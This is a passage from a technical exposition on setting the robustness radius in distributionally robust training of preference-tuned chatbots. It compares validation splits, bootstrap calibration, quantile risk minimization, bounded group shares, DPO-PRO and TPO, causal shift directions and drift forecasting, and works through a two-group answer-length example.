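The obvious fix is to test on data that differs from the training data in the way that future users might. With leave-one-group-out validation, the developer trains on every country but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each country.

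Suppose the users in the two-group example come from five equally large countries. The table shows what happens when the developer leaves out each country in turn. The fourth column gives the total variation radius above which the robust choice changes from short answers to medium ones.

| Country left out | Group B share there | Group B share in training data | Radius where the choice changes | Score of short answers there |
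|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 23.75% | 0.1375 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 10% | 22.5% | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 15% | 21.25% | 0.1625 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 20% | 20% | 0.175 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 50% | 12.5% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

Medium answers score 0.70 everywhere, so only country 5 would benefit from guarding. Here are the results for three radii:

| Radius | Average over the five countries | Worst country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
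| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A developer who looks at the average will not guard at all, and one who looks at the worst country will choose 0.3. The middle setting, 0.2, is the worst of the three. With it, the developer gives medium answers to the four countries that prefer short ones on average, and short answers to country 5, because the other four contain too few people from group B to reveal the danger.

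For a time split, the developer trains on early data and tests on late data. Suppose group B made up 14% of users in the first year and 26% in the second. Random folds mix the two years and hide the change. Training on the first year and testing on the second exposes it, but short answers still score higher in the second year, 0.79 to 0.70. If group B grows by another 12 points next year, it will reach 38% and medium answers will be very slightly better. Whether that growth will continue is a forecast that the developer can't check with the time split. A time split is most informative when the gap between training and test data is about as long as the gap between a model's training and its replacement.

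| Data held out | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random people | Estimation error | Any deployment shift |
| One topic | Prompt shift | Changes of taste on familiar topics |
| One country or user group | Differences in both requests and preferences | Populations with no data at all |
| The latest months | All movement during those months | Movement after the last month |

Splitting data by country or month mixes prompt shift with preference shift. To separate them, the developer can show the same pairs of answers to judges in several countries, or to new judges a year later. Because the requests and answers are fixed, any difference in verdicts beyond sampling error comes from preferences. No split of comparison data, however, can show whether some judges apply a stricter standard than others.

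### Looking beyond the average score

Perhaps the trouble with random folds lies in the score as well as the split. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, argue that the average is the wrong thing to look at, because robust methods mainly reduce variance. They study a decision x with a reward f that depends on an uncertain outcome Y, and solve

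max over x of [ min over Q of { E_Q[f(x, Y)] + (1/δ) · D(Q, Pₙ) } ]

where Pₙ is the sample and D is a divergence such as KL. Moving away from the sample costs the imaginary adversary 1/δ per unit, so δ = 0 is ordinary optimization and a larger δ means more guarding. For KL divergence and a small δ, the inner minimum is approximately

mean reward − (δ/2) · variance of the reward

This is the variance penalty from the reward-model ensemble, with 1/δ in place of β and the variance taken over data examples instead of reward models.

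The ordinary solution maximizes the mean. A smooth function is nearly flat around its maximum, so a small step away barely lowers the mean. The variance need not be at its minimum there, so the same step can reduce it substantially. With a very large sample, a small δ lowers the mean by about cδ²/2 and the variance by about 2cδ, where c depends on the problem. At δ = 0.1, the variance falls 40 times as much as the mean. With a finite sample, robustness can raise the mean slightly, but that effect shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

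Gotoh and colleagues therefore choose δ from a curve of the reward's mean against its variance, which they estimate with the bootstrap. From a data set of n examples, they draw n with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. They solve the robust problem on this resampled data for each δ, then calculate the mean and variance of the reward on the original data. After many repetitions, they average the results and plot one point for each δ. The developer picks a point just before further guarding starts to lower the mean reward a lot for little reduction in variance.

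They tried this on a portfolio of ten industries, using 50 months of returns from 1968 to 1972:

| Way of choosing | δ |
|---|---|
| Highest bootstrap mean | 0 |
| Mean–variance curve | 2 to 5 |
| 90%, 95% or 99% confidence set | 30, 31 or 33 |

They then tested the portfolios on three later 50-month periods, running up to 1985. In each, a higher δ reduced both the mean and the variance, as expected from the curve. The portfolios based on confidence sets had low variance but lost a lot of mean utility. In this example, the usual confidence levels guard far too much against shift, and ordinary validation results in no guarding at all.

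The two-group developer could apply the same idea by giving medium answers to a random tenth of requests. Average satisfaction would fall from 0.84 to 0.826, or 1.7%, while the variance between users would fall by 19%. The loss in satisfaction is proportional to the share of requests changed, not to its square. The theory assumes that the decision can move freely in every direction, but short answers are at one end of the range of options, and average satisfaction does not level off there.

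A lower variance limits the harm from a change in the mix of users, as the link between variance and the chi-square radius implies. The curve therefore gives a developer a reason to guard against such a change even when the held-out average doesn't. But it doesn't show how much the mix will change, and the resampled users all come from the original data. Gotoh and colleagues call a δ between 2 and 5 reasonable, and accept that some people may prefer a value above 10.

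Another option is to check the robust model's guarantee by counting how often the loss on held-out data stays below the worst-case loss. Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026) set the radius this way in their experiments in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*. In the simulated experiments, they divide 500 held-out outcomes into 50 batches of 10. For each candidate radius, they solve the robust problem again and count the batches whose average loss is no higher than the worst-case loss. They choose the smallest radius for which at least 90% of batches meet this condition. If no candidate reaches 90%, they keep doubling the largest radius until one does.

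Unlike cross-validation on the average, this rule can lead to a positive radius even if the population is stable. The radius depends largely on the size of the batch, which has nothing to do with how much the users will change. In the two-group example, the guarantee for short answers at a radius of zero is an average satisfaction of 0.84. A batch of ten people meets it only if no more than two belong to group B, which happens 68% of the time. A radius of 0.1 allows three, which raises the figure to 88%. Allowing four would take a radius of 0.2, but by then the robust choice is medium answers, which score 0.70 in every batch. So the developer ends up with medium answers even though nobody's preferences have changed. With batches of 100 people, a radius of 0.05 would be enough, and the developer would keep short answers. With batches of 1,000, the radius would be about 0.016.

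The rule responds to actual shift in the data when the developer reapplies it over time. In a second experiment, on Indianapolis power cuts, Zhou and colleagues multiply each month's radius by a factor that depends on coverage, meaning how often the guarantee held over the previous 12 months. The factor rises by 0.5 when coverage is 5 percentage points below the 90% target but falls by only about 0.06 when coverage is 5 points above it, so the radius grows much faster than it shrinks.

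This works only after the guarantee has started to fail. It can also hide the worse problem of an outdated model, which can still meet its guarantee if the guarantee becomes loose enough. Over the 92 months of the experiment, the method that kept its original forecasting model became more and more conservative. Zhou and colleagues also caution that passing in 90% of batches doesn't show that the uncertainty set contains the true distribution. For a chatbot, the monthly version would require a steady supply of new human ratings and frequent retraining.

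### Using variation in the data as a sample of future shift

The people and requests in a single data set differ from one another, and a developer can use those differences as a guide to how much future data might differ. Cauchois and colleagues see no reason why future data would shift less than the variation visible in the validation data. Their method builds prediction sets, which are lists of possible labels that should include the right one with a probability of, for example, 95%. The method produces a radius but doesn't train a robust model.

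They look for the part of the validation data where the prediction sets fail most often. To keep the search manageable, they consider only regions that lie between two parallel boundaries, or on one side of a single boundary, and that contain at least a fixed fraction of the data, such as a third. They then enlarge the prediction sets until coverage reaches 95% in these regions, for most of the directions they try, and calculate the radius that would have required the same enlargement. If the prediction sets have to cover 98% of the data overall to cover 95% of the worst region, the chi-square radius is

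(0.98 − 0.95)² / (0.98 × 0.02) ≈ 0.046

One test of the method used new images that other researchers had collected by following the original procedures for two standard benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Ordinary prediction sets covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images instead of 95%, and 80% of the new ImageNet images instead of 90%. The robust sets covered more in both cases without becoming much larger. This is good evidence that variation within a data set can be informative about a real shift that nobody designed.

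Two problems limit its use for preference data. First, the developer has to choose the size of the smallest region to protect, and in the two-group example this choice determines which answer length the model favors. If the features identify group B perfectly, the worst third of the data is 60% group B, so protecting it favors medium answers, while the worst 60% is only a third group B, so protecting that favors short ones. Second, the search only considers changes in the mix of inputs. If the inputs are requests, it can reveal that the model handles chemistry badly, but not what would happen if people started judging the same chemistry answers differently. Adding facts about users to the inputs would help, as long as the future disagreement resembles one that exists today.

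Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, start from labeled groups, which they call domains. These could be hospitals, cameras or countries. They assume that the domains in the training data and those the model will meet later are independent draws from one larger population of domains. Each model then has a distribution of losses across domains, and they choose the model with the smallest α-quantile:

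min over f of F_f⁻¹(α)

Here F_f⁻¹(α) is the lowest loss that model f stays at or below in a fraction α of domains. With α = 1 this is the worst case, and with α = 0.5 it is the median. With α = 0.9, the developer wants the lowest loss that the model can achieve in nine out of ten new domains. A product manager can have an opinion about that target, unlike a KL radius of 0.08.

In the five-country example, short answers have losses of 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.16 and 0.40, and medium answers have a loss of 0.30 everywhere. Short answers are better for any α up to 0.8, and medium answers are better above that. The developer no longer has to choose between the average and the worst country, but must decide whether one country in five is worth protecting.

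Eastwood and colleagues tested the method on animal photographs taken by automatic cameras, using 243 cameras for training and 48 others for testing. They compared it with ordinary training and with a form of DRO that minimizes the loss on the worst training group.

| Training method | Average loss | 90th percentile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Worst-group DRO | 1.73 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
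| Quantile, α = 0.5 | 1.11 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| Quantile, α = 0.75 | 1.05 | 2.35 | 5.45 |
| Quantile, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Training for the worst group gave worse results than ordinary training, even on the worst camera. The quantile method did better on average and at the 90th percentile for all four values of α shown here. On the worst camera, α = 0.99 gave by far the best result, but α = 0.75 did worse than ordinary training. Eastwood and colleagues also warn that 48 test cameras may not be representative, which could explain why guarding appeared to improve the average. On a set of molecules with over 40,000 test groups, ordinary training had the lowest average loss, 0.051 against 0.053 for α = 0.99, but its worst loss was more than twice as high, at 16.04 against 7.16.

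### Leaked answers and too few groups

A developer who uses country 5 to choose a radius of 0.3 can't then present the score of 0.70 in country 5 as evidence that the model will cope with new countries, because they chose the radius knowing how country 5 behaved. Noise makes the problem worse. If 20 settings all have a true score of 0.70 and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.02, the best setting will appear to score about 0.74.

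To test the method fairly, the developer sets country 5 aside and chooses the radius by leaving out each of the other four countries in turn. None of those four has more than 20% of its users in group B, so short answers win in every one, even by the worst-country standard. The developer therefore chooses no guarding, and the model scores 0.60 in country 5. If country 5 had influenced the choice, the reported score would have been 0.70. The lower score correctly estimates how poorly the method handles a country unlike those used to choose the radius.

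Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common testbed with seven data sets, nine algorithms and three ways of choosing settings. With careful implementation, ordinary training performed as well as the best specialized methods. A sceptic can take this as support for not guarding against shift, which is also the choice that validation on random folds favors.

Eastwood and colleagues reply that the specialized methods looked useless because researchers compared only averages. A method that gives up a little average performance to avoid disasters will look slightly worse in such a comparison, as the molecule results illustrate. The reply is fair, but it doesn't justify every robust method, since worst-group DRO did so badly on the camera photographs. On five of the testbed's data sets, with settings chosen only from the training domains, the quantile method averaged 64.1% accuracy, ordinary training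 63.3% and worst-group DRO 60.9%. Eastwood and colleagues don't compare the tails there because each data set has only four or six domains.

That shortage is a serious problem for any method that learns from differences between groups. With five randomly chosen countries, there is a 59% chance that none comes from the worst tenth of all countries. A developer would need 29 countries for a 95% chance of including at least one from the worst tenth, and 299 for the same chance of including one from the worst hundredth. Eastwood and colleagues smooth the observed losses so that the estimated tail extends beyond the largest one, but with so few groups the result depends heavily on the smoothing rule. For short answers in the five-country example, the 99th-percentile loss is about 0.46 with one standard rule and 0.58 with another. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that with few domains, α still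 controls how cautious the model is but can no longer be read as a precise probability.

Splitting the data by time period doesn't solve the shortage. A company with two years of data has 24 months, but neighboring months resemble each other, so they amount to far fewer than 24 independent draws. And if preferences move steadily in one direction, next year's months won't come from the same population as the past ones.

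Defenders of validation answer that the data can be collected differently. Eastwood and colleagues suggest choosing 100 American hospitals at random, training on their data, and then deploying the model in all American hospitals, where it should succeed with a probability of about α. A chatbot developer could likewise sample user communities at random instead of using whichever raters are easiest to hire, and could set some communities aside for a final test to prevent leakage. This would cost more than random folds, but it would give the held-out score a clear meaning.

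The hospital plan could still fail at new hospitals, as Eastwood and colleagues admit. For a chatbot, the equivalent is a country where it launches next year. The developer may know the country's languages, school system and laws in detail but have no comparisons from anyone who lives there.

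## Setting it from knowledge of which shifts can happen

Before launching in a new country, a developer can often estimate how many people will sign up and how old they will be. Neither the sample size nor a held-out score reflects these estimates. Instead of relying on either, the developer can decide what can change, build the uncertainty set from those changes alone, and then choose its size.

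Most robust methods use a ball as their uncertainty set, meaning every distribution within a given distance of the training data. The ball includes shifts in which the requests a model handles worst become more common in every country and on every topic at once, which no launch or change in fashion would cause. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* that a ball large enough to cover the realistic shifts may also contain impossible ones, while a smaller ball may miss realistic ones.

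Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove that guarding against every distribution in a ball can leave the choice of classifier unchanged. Their result covers classification, where a model is either right or wrong on each example, and balls based on a family of divergences that includes KL. The worst distribution in the ball puts as much weight as it can on the model's errors, so the worst-case error depends only on how many errors the model makes, not on which examples it gets wrong. The model with the fewest errors on the training data therefore also has the lowest worst-case error, at any radius that leaves the worst case below 100%.

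Suppose two models predict which answer people will prefer, and group B makes up 20% of users:

| | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | Errors today | Worst case, any shift up to 0.1 | Worst case, only group shares shift by up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0% | 50% | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Model 2 | 12% | 12% | 12% | 22% | 12% |

The distances are in total variation. With an unrestricted ball, model 1 scores better at every radius, although it does no better than a coin toss for group B. When only the group shares can change, model 2 scores better once group B exceeds 24% of users. Hu and colleagues also show that training with a smooth loss doesn't solve the problem. Robust training then amounts to ordinary training with a steeper loss, which makes the model more sensitive to outliers. To address this, they make assumptions about the structure of the shift.

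### Known groups with bounded shares

The simplest assumption is that the mix of users changes while the distribution within each group stays the same. The uncertainty set then consists of mixtures of the groups' distributions, and the developer chooses which mixtures to allow. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) uses such a set for decisions like who should receive a treatment. The groups' shares can vary within a divergence bound, but the treatment's effect within each group is fixed.

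If the developer allows every mixture of groups, the worst case is the worst group, so a few people whom no model could satisfy can dominate training. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) describes one remedy, averaging over the worst k groups instead of using only the worst one, though the developer must then choose k.

Wang, Bühlmann and Guo (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, use outside knowledge more directly. They start from the shares that an expert expects, q_prior, and allow any shares q that satisfy

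‖q − q_prior‖₂ ≤ ρ

where the left side is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists of shares. *StablePCA* (2025) has the same constraint and suggests a second source for the expected shares, a small sample from the new population. There ρ expresses how much confidence the developer has in the expected shares.

These numbers can come from a planned launch. Suppose the assistant from the two-group example has 1 million users today. For each of two possible launches, the market plan gives a range for the number of new users, and a survey in the launch country gives a range for how many of them want detail, as group B does.

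| | Small launch | Large launch |
|---|---|---|
| New users | 0.2 to 0.5 million | 3 to 6 million |
| Share of new users in group B | 60% to 70% | 75% to 85% |
| Group B share after the launch | 27% to 37% | 61% to 76% |
| Lowest satisfaction, short answers | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Lowest satisfaction, medium answers | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Lowest satisfaction, long answers | 0.49 | 0.73 |

The lower end of the third row combines the fewest new users with the lowest share in group B, and the upper end combines the two highest figures. For the small launch, the developer should keep short answers, though the margin is small. For the large one, they should switch to long answers, but no ball around today's mix would lead to that choice. The ball would need a radius of 0.56 to include a group B share of 76%. It would then also include a future with no group B users, where long answers score 0.30, so the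 robust choice would be medium answers. The developer gains mostly from moving the center of the set, not from shrinking it.

Setting the bound this way also lets people outside the training team debate it. If 70% of the new users belong to group B, its share will pass 37.5% once the launch brings in about 540,000 people. A sales team can judge whether that is likely. A census can supply the age, language and education of the country's residents, but the people who sign up for a chatbot may be younger or richer than average. A pilot avoids this problem if its users resemble later users. With 200 pilot users, the developer can estimate a group share near 60% to within about 7 percentage points.

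The size of a shift also depends on the distance used to measure it. With two groups, the straight-line distance is √2 times the total variation distance, so if group B grows from 20% to 37.5%, the shift is 0.247 in straight-line distance and 0.175 in total variation distance.

Even without comparisons from the new country, the developer may have requests from a pilot. Wang, Bühlmann and Guo use this kind of data to define an uncertainty set in which the inputs follow the distribution observed in the target population. Only the relation between inputs and outcomes is uncertain, and they assume it is a mixture of the relations in the known groups. For a chatbot, the pilot requests would show how prompts shift, leaving only the shift in preferences unknown. Their results are for regression, where the robust model is a weighted average of models trained separately on each group.

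Developers who have no view about the future mix of groups default to allowing every mixture. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) instead suggests centering the set of allowed mixtures on each group's share of the training data. For preference data, those shares are a weak guess at the future mix because they depend on which raters the developer managed to hire.

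### Uncertainty only in the verdicts

Group shares don't help a developer who expects the same users to change their minds. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) propose DPO-PRO, a method that treats the requests and answers as reliable and guards only against errors in the verdicts. They argue that developers control which requests and answers go into the data, so uncertainty about these shrinks as the data grows. But people keep disagreeing with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier judgments, however many verdicts the developer collects.

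For each pair of answers, let q be the estimated probability that a person prefers the first answer. The true probability p can take any value that satisfies

(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) ≤ ρ

which is a limit on chi-square divergence. The worst case is the value of p that most contradicts the model. If the model favors the first answer, this is q − √(ρq(1 − q)), or 0 if that is negative. If the model favors the second answer, the minus becomes a plus and the limit is 1.

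Now let M be the score gap inside the DPO loss, positive when the model favors the first answer, and let φ(M) = log(1 + e^(−M)). Unless the worst case hits 0 or 1, the robust loss for the pair is

qφ(M) + (1 − q)φ(−M) + √(ρq(1 − q)) · |M|

The first two terms are the ordinary DPO loss, averaged over the two possible verdicts. The third term penalizes confidence, and for a given gap the penalty is largest when people are evenly split. The method doesn't have to search for a worst case during training, so it takes hardly more compute than DPO.

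When the majority for an answer is small enough, the worst case reaches 50% and the best score gap is zero, which means the model learns nothing from that pair. Solving for this point gives a more intuitive reading of the three radii that Kim and colleagues tried:

| Radius (ρ) | An 80% majority could fall to | Model ignores majorities below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 76% | 54% |
| 0.03 | 73% | 59% |
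| 0.1 | 67% | 65% |

Kim and colleagues give no rule for choosing ρ. They tested the three values on UltraFeedback, a public collection of comparisons, after mixing each preference probability with its opposite to imitate wrong verdicts. A reward model then compared each trained model's answers with the preferred answers in the data. The table shows how often the trained model won:

| Method | No reversed verdicts | 30% reversed | 60% reversed |
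|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3% | 27.7% | 23.2% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

The smallest radius did best with clean data, and the largest did best when most verdicts were wrong. At error rates in between, ordinary DPO beat all three radii. A developer would therefore need to know how unreliable the verdicts are before picking a radius, which is what the radius is supposed to express. A second task, designing reward functions for a public health program, used a fixed ρ of 0.1. With clean data, DPO-PRO won 35% of comparisons and DPO won 55%. When 30% of verdicts were reversed, DPO-PRO won 64% and DPO won 45%.

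The missing number could come from the survey described earlier, in which people in several countries judge the same pairs. If 80% prefer the first answer at home and 65% prefer it abroad, the divergence for that pair is 0.14. A radius that covers nine out of ten pairs would be defensible, after allowing for sampling error, which can be large. In the public health task, q came from ten judgments per pair by a language model. With ten judgments, one standard error corresponds to a ρ of exactly 0.1, so sampling error alone could take up the whole radius.

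DPO-PRO also needs several votes per pair, or a probability from a reward model or a language model acting as judge. With a single verdict, q is 0 or 1, the set contains only q, and the method reduces to ordinary DPO unless the developer softens the labels by hand. A more basic weakness is that DPO-PRO doesn't allow for prompt shift. The argument for trusting the requests is based on how developers collect data, but after release users write the requests.

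### A radius for each level

TPO, the method from Jian and Yang with separate radii for three kinds of shift, has room for all of these changes at once:

| Level | What the radius limits | Largest value tried | Possible source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group shares | Share of users replaced by members of other groups | 0.2 | Market plans, census data |
| Requests within a group | Movement of a request in the model's numerical representation | 0.01 | Requests from a pilot |
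| Verdicts within a group | Share of verdicts that could reverse | 0.2 | Repeat surveys with the same pairs |

The third radius is the easiest to interpret. For a recorded verdict with score gap M, the worst-case loss is

φ(M) + ρ · max(M, 0)

and the gap that minimizes it is log((1 − ρ)/ρ) for any ρ between 0 and 0.5. If 10% of verdicts could reverse, this gap is 2.2, at which the model gives the chosen answer a 90% chance of winning. Under ordinary DPO, a single verdict pushes the gap up without limit. Unlike DPO-PRO, TPO therefore works with one vote per pair, but within a group it makes the same allowance for a near-unanimous verdict as for a close one.

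When ρ is 0.5 or higher, the best gap is zero, so guarding can make the model indifferent between two answers but never make it favor the rejected one. A developer who expects 70% of the algebra pupils to come to prefer hints would therefore do better to collect new comparisons than to raise the radius.

It is much harder to find a value for the request radius, because market researchers don't use its units. During training, TPO moves the numerical representation of each request in the direction that most increases the loss, up to a limit that the radius sets. Jian and Yang tested TPO by replacing at most one word per request with a synonym, which is a much smaller change than a switch from algebra to chemistry.

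TPO also assumes that the worst cases at all three levels happen together. Suppose a developer of the two-group assistant allows group B to grow by 10 percentage points and 10% of group A to adopt group B's tastes. Neither allowance alone justifies medium answers. Together they raise the share of users with group B's tastes to 37%, just short of the switch to medium answers. A developer who adds a comfortable margin at each level can easily end up with far more protection than intended.

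Jian and Yang's experiments show how easily one can misjudge the size of a shift even when its kind is clear. They divided short English texts into six groups. The group shares were 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 3% in training, and all equal in the test for group shift. The total variation distance between the two mixes is 0.317, but the largest group radius they tried was 0.2, so the test mix lay outside the set at every radius. They had designed the shift themselves, but they chose the radii by accuracy on validation data with the same mix as the training data, which could not reveal the shift.

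TPO nevertheless had higher average accuracy than DPO under every shift Jian and Yang tested, on both of their main models. But its separate protections didn't always work best against the shifts they were meant for. When preferences changed, the smaller model scored 82.9% with ordinary DPO, 83.3% with protection only for verdicts and 85.0% with protection only for requests. Better-chosen radii might have changed this result, but it is a reason to doubt that a developer who correctly predicts a preference shift will know which radius to raise. Jian and Yang acknowledge that they have no principled rule for choosing the three values.

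### Directions learned from past environments

A developer may not be able to list what will change but may have data from several environments, such as countries, months or earlier product versions. The differences between them reveal directions in which the data tend to move. Yang and colleagues describe one method that uses them, DRIG (Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients). It minimizes

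R₀ + γ · Σ wₑ(Rₑ − R₀)

where R₀ is the model's average squared error in a reference environment, Rₑ is its error in environment e, and the weights wₑ sum to 1. With γ = 0, the developer trains for the reference environment alone, and with γ = 1, for the weighted average of all the environments. A larger γ guards against shifts in the same directions as those already observed, but stronger. A related method, anchor regression, replaces the environments with a measured outside variable that drives the shifts.

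These guarantees rest on a causal model, which specifies which relations between variables stay fixed when others change. In both methods, γ multiplies the variance of the observed shifts, so γ = 4 covers shifts about twice as large as those in the data. The developer still has to pick γ, and could do so by comparing the next launch with typical past ones. If the new country differs from the home market twice as much as earlier ones did, 4 is a natural choice. But the theory covers linear models, so for a language model γ would only be a guide and would not guarantee protection.

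Yang and colleagues also have a method for a developer with data from only one environment. It creates artificial environments by reweighting the data according to the model's own predictions, for example by keeping only the cases with low predictions, and penalizes models whose error changes between environments. The developer must choose the strength of the penalty. Reweighting changes only the mix of inputs, so for preference data it would cover some prompt shifts but no preference shift.

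The next shift may go in a direction that none of the environments has shown. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, work out the lowest worst-case error that any method could achieve in a linear model. This error levels off as shifts in directions already seen get stronger, but it keeps growing in proportion to the squared size of a shift in a new direction. If a large shift in a new direction is possible, the best model ignores the inputs that such a shift would affect, even if they are useful today.

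They tested this on gene activity in single cells, predicting the activity of one gene from that of three others. The training data came from undisturbed cells and from cells in which researchers had switched off one of the three. When the test cells had the same gene switched off, anchor regression and DRIG did best. When the test data included cells with a different gene switched off, both methods were guarding in the wrong direction and did worse than ordinary least squares regression, which doesn't guard against shifts.

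The method that Kostin and colleagues propose performed better, but the developer has to supply more: a limit on the shift in the familiar directions, another for the new ones, and a cap on how strongly the inputs could affect the outcome. They note that the developer can calculate the limits on the shift directly using unlabeled data from the new population, which is another reason to run a pilot. A pilot with 1,000 people in the new country would show whether their requests differ in ways not seen in earlier launches, but the requests alone wouldn't show how those people judge the answers.

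### Missing groups and uncertain shares

A developer may be certain that group B will grow but have no idea whether it will reach 30% or 50%. It may then be easier to start from a tolerable loss. Defenders of structured sets can answer that a sales team can at least dispute an estimate of group B's future share. The developer can ask several people separately for a low and a high figure and train for the widest range. These people should include some who did not write the market plan, since market plans are often also sales targets.

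Groups that aren't on the list are a harder problem. Suppose the new country contains a group C that gives medium answers a score of only 0.1. No mixture of groups A and B scores medium answers below 0.70, so the developer believes satisfaction of at least 0.70 is guaranteed. If group C makes up 20% of users, satisfaction falls to 0.58.

A developer could assume that some share of users will come from unknown groups and be completely dissatisfied. If that share is 10%, the guarantee for medium answers falls from 0.70 to 0.63. This gives a more realistic estimate of the risk, but it doesn't help the developer choose a style, because every guarantee falls by the same proportion.

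A more useful approach is to let each group's distribution vary. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, put a Wasserstein ball around each group's data and allow every mixture of the distributions inside those balls. This covers a new group that resembles an existing one. But it again requires a radius, now for every group, and it allows, on a smaller scale, some of the implausible shifts that the group structure was meant to exclude.

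The group shares may be uncertain too, because developers often don't know who belongs to which group. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) covers data in which only some examples have group labels. Its method trains for the worst assignment of the unlabeled examples that keeps each group's total within a margin ε of a known share. A census or a small labeled sample could supply that share. This works for age or language, where an outside count exists, but it wouldn't work for the six groups in Jian and Yang's experiment, because they came from an algorithm that sorts texts by similarity and have no outside count.

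Wang, Bühlmann and Guo acknowledge that narrowing the set with outside knowledge still trades robustness for accuracy, so how much structure to impose depends on how much the developer trusts that knowledge. If the developer has results from a pilot and a survey before launch, a narrow range of group shares seems reasonable. If the developer is guessing at the groups, a ball around the training data has the advantage of not requiring anyone to specify the shift in advance.

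Outside sources also give better information about who will arrive than about how existing users will change. The developer of the algebra assistant can learn from a market plan to expect adult learners next spring, but not whether the current pupils will come to prefer hints. To predict that, the developer would need repeated measurements of the same pupils' preferences and some reason to think the pace of change will continue.

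## Forecasting the shift up to the next update

A developer who retrains regularly needs a model that suits its users only until the next version replaces it. OpenAI made five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), so each version served for little more than two months on average. Over so short a period, the best guide to how much users' wants will change is the amount of recent change.

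A radius based on the forecast shift grows when users change faster and shrinks when the developer retrains sooner. If the developer repeats the same survey every few months, the results cover both new users and existing users who change their minds.

### From monthly drift to a radius

In the time-split example, group B averaged 14% of users in the first year of data and 26% in the second, so its share grew by about one percentage point a month. Its average over both years, 20%, was its share at the midpoint of the data, a year before release. By release day, its share had reached 32%. The forecast therefore has to start from the middle of the data. It should end in the middle of the model's life, because average satisfaction in this example depends only on group B's average share.

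| Time until the next update | Average group B share until then | Distance from the training mix | Satisfaction with short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 33.5% | 0.135 | 0.73 |
| 6 months | 35% | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| 12 months | 38% | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| 24 months | 44% | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Medium answers score 0.70 throughout, so if the forecast is exactly right, a developer who retrains within 11 months should keep short answers. If nine in ten past forecasts over a similar period were off by at most 3 points, the developer adds 0.03 to the radius. The six-month radius then becomes 0.18, and the robust choice changes to medium answers.

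These distances are in total variation. A developer whose method uses KL divergence should convert the total shift rather than convert each month's shift and add the results. One month's growth from 20% to 21% is a KL divergence of 0.0003, and 18 times that is 0.0056. The KL divergence for the full 18 points, from 20% to 38%, is 0.086, about fifteen times as much.

Survey noise can also look like drift. With 1,000 people in each monthly survey, the measured share would change by 1.4 points in a typical month even if the true share stayed at 20%. Adding up the sizes of twelve such changes would give an apparent drift of 17 points a year. Comparing surveys a year apart is safer, because a true change of 12 points would be much larger than the noise.

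Multiplying by the number of months is right only if users keep moving in the same direction. Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann (2025), in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, allow for other patterns by assuming that the distribution k periods ago lies within

k^η · ρ

of the next period's distribution, where ρ is the drift in one period and η is between 0 and 1. Steady movement corresponds to η = 1. If the monthly changes go up and down at random, movement grows with the square root of time, so η = 0.5 and 18 months of drift is only about four times one month's.

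Keehan and colleagues also change the center of the uncertainty set by giving recent data more weight. Their radius has to cover the weighted average drift plus an allowance for sampling error. Putting more weight on recent months reduces the drift but increases the sampling error, because it leaves fewer effective observations. For steady drift, they find that weights falling in a straight line with age work well. With 24 months of data, these weights cut the average distance to the next month from 12.5 months of drift under equal weights to 8.7, while keeping the equivalent of about 18 equally weighted months of data. Discarding the oldest data to reach the same average age would leave about 16. In simulated decisions about how much stock to order, the straight-line weights performed better than both a cutoff date and exponential weights.

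Their theory assumes the drift is known. In practice, they suggest choosing the drift settings by how well the resulting decisions perform, which is a form of validation and has the same limits.

### Learning the radius from forecast errors

Some periods are harder to forecast than others, and a single allowance for error does not account for this. Guo (2026), in *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trains one neural network to forecast the next outcome and another to predict how large the forecast's error could be. The uncertainty set is centered on the forecast, with the predicted error as its radius.

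The radius should be a high quantile of the forecast errors, such as the 90th percentile. The second network learns it by minimizing the pinball loss:

ℓ(e, ρ) = (τ − 1{e ≤ ρ}) · (e − ρ)

Here e is the size of the forecast error, and 1{e ≤ ρ} is 1 if the error is within the radius and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.9, the loss is 0.9 times the amount by which the error exceeds the radius, or 0.1 times the amount by which the radius exceeds the error. Widening the radius slightly therefore lowers the loss by 0.9 per unit in each period with a larger error and raises it by 0.1 per unit in each of the others. These effects balance when one period in ten has a larger error, so the radius that minimizes the total loss is the 90th percentile of the errors.

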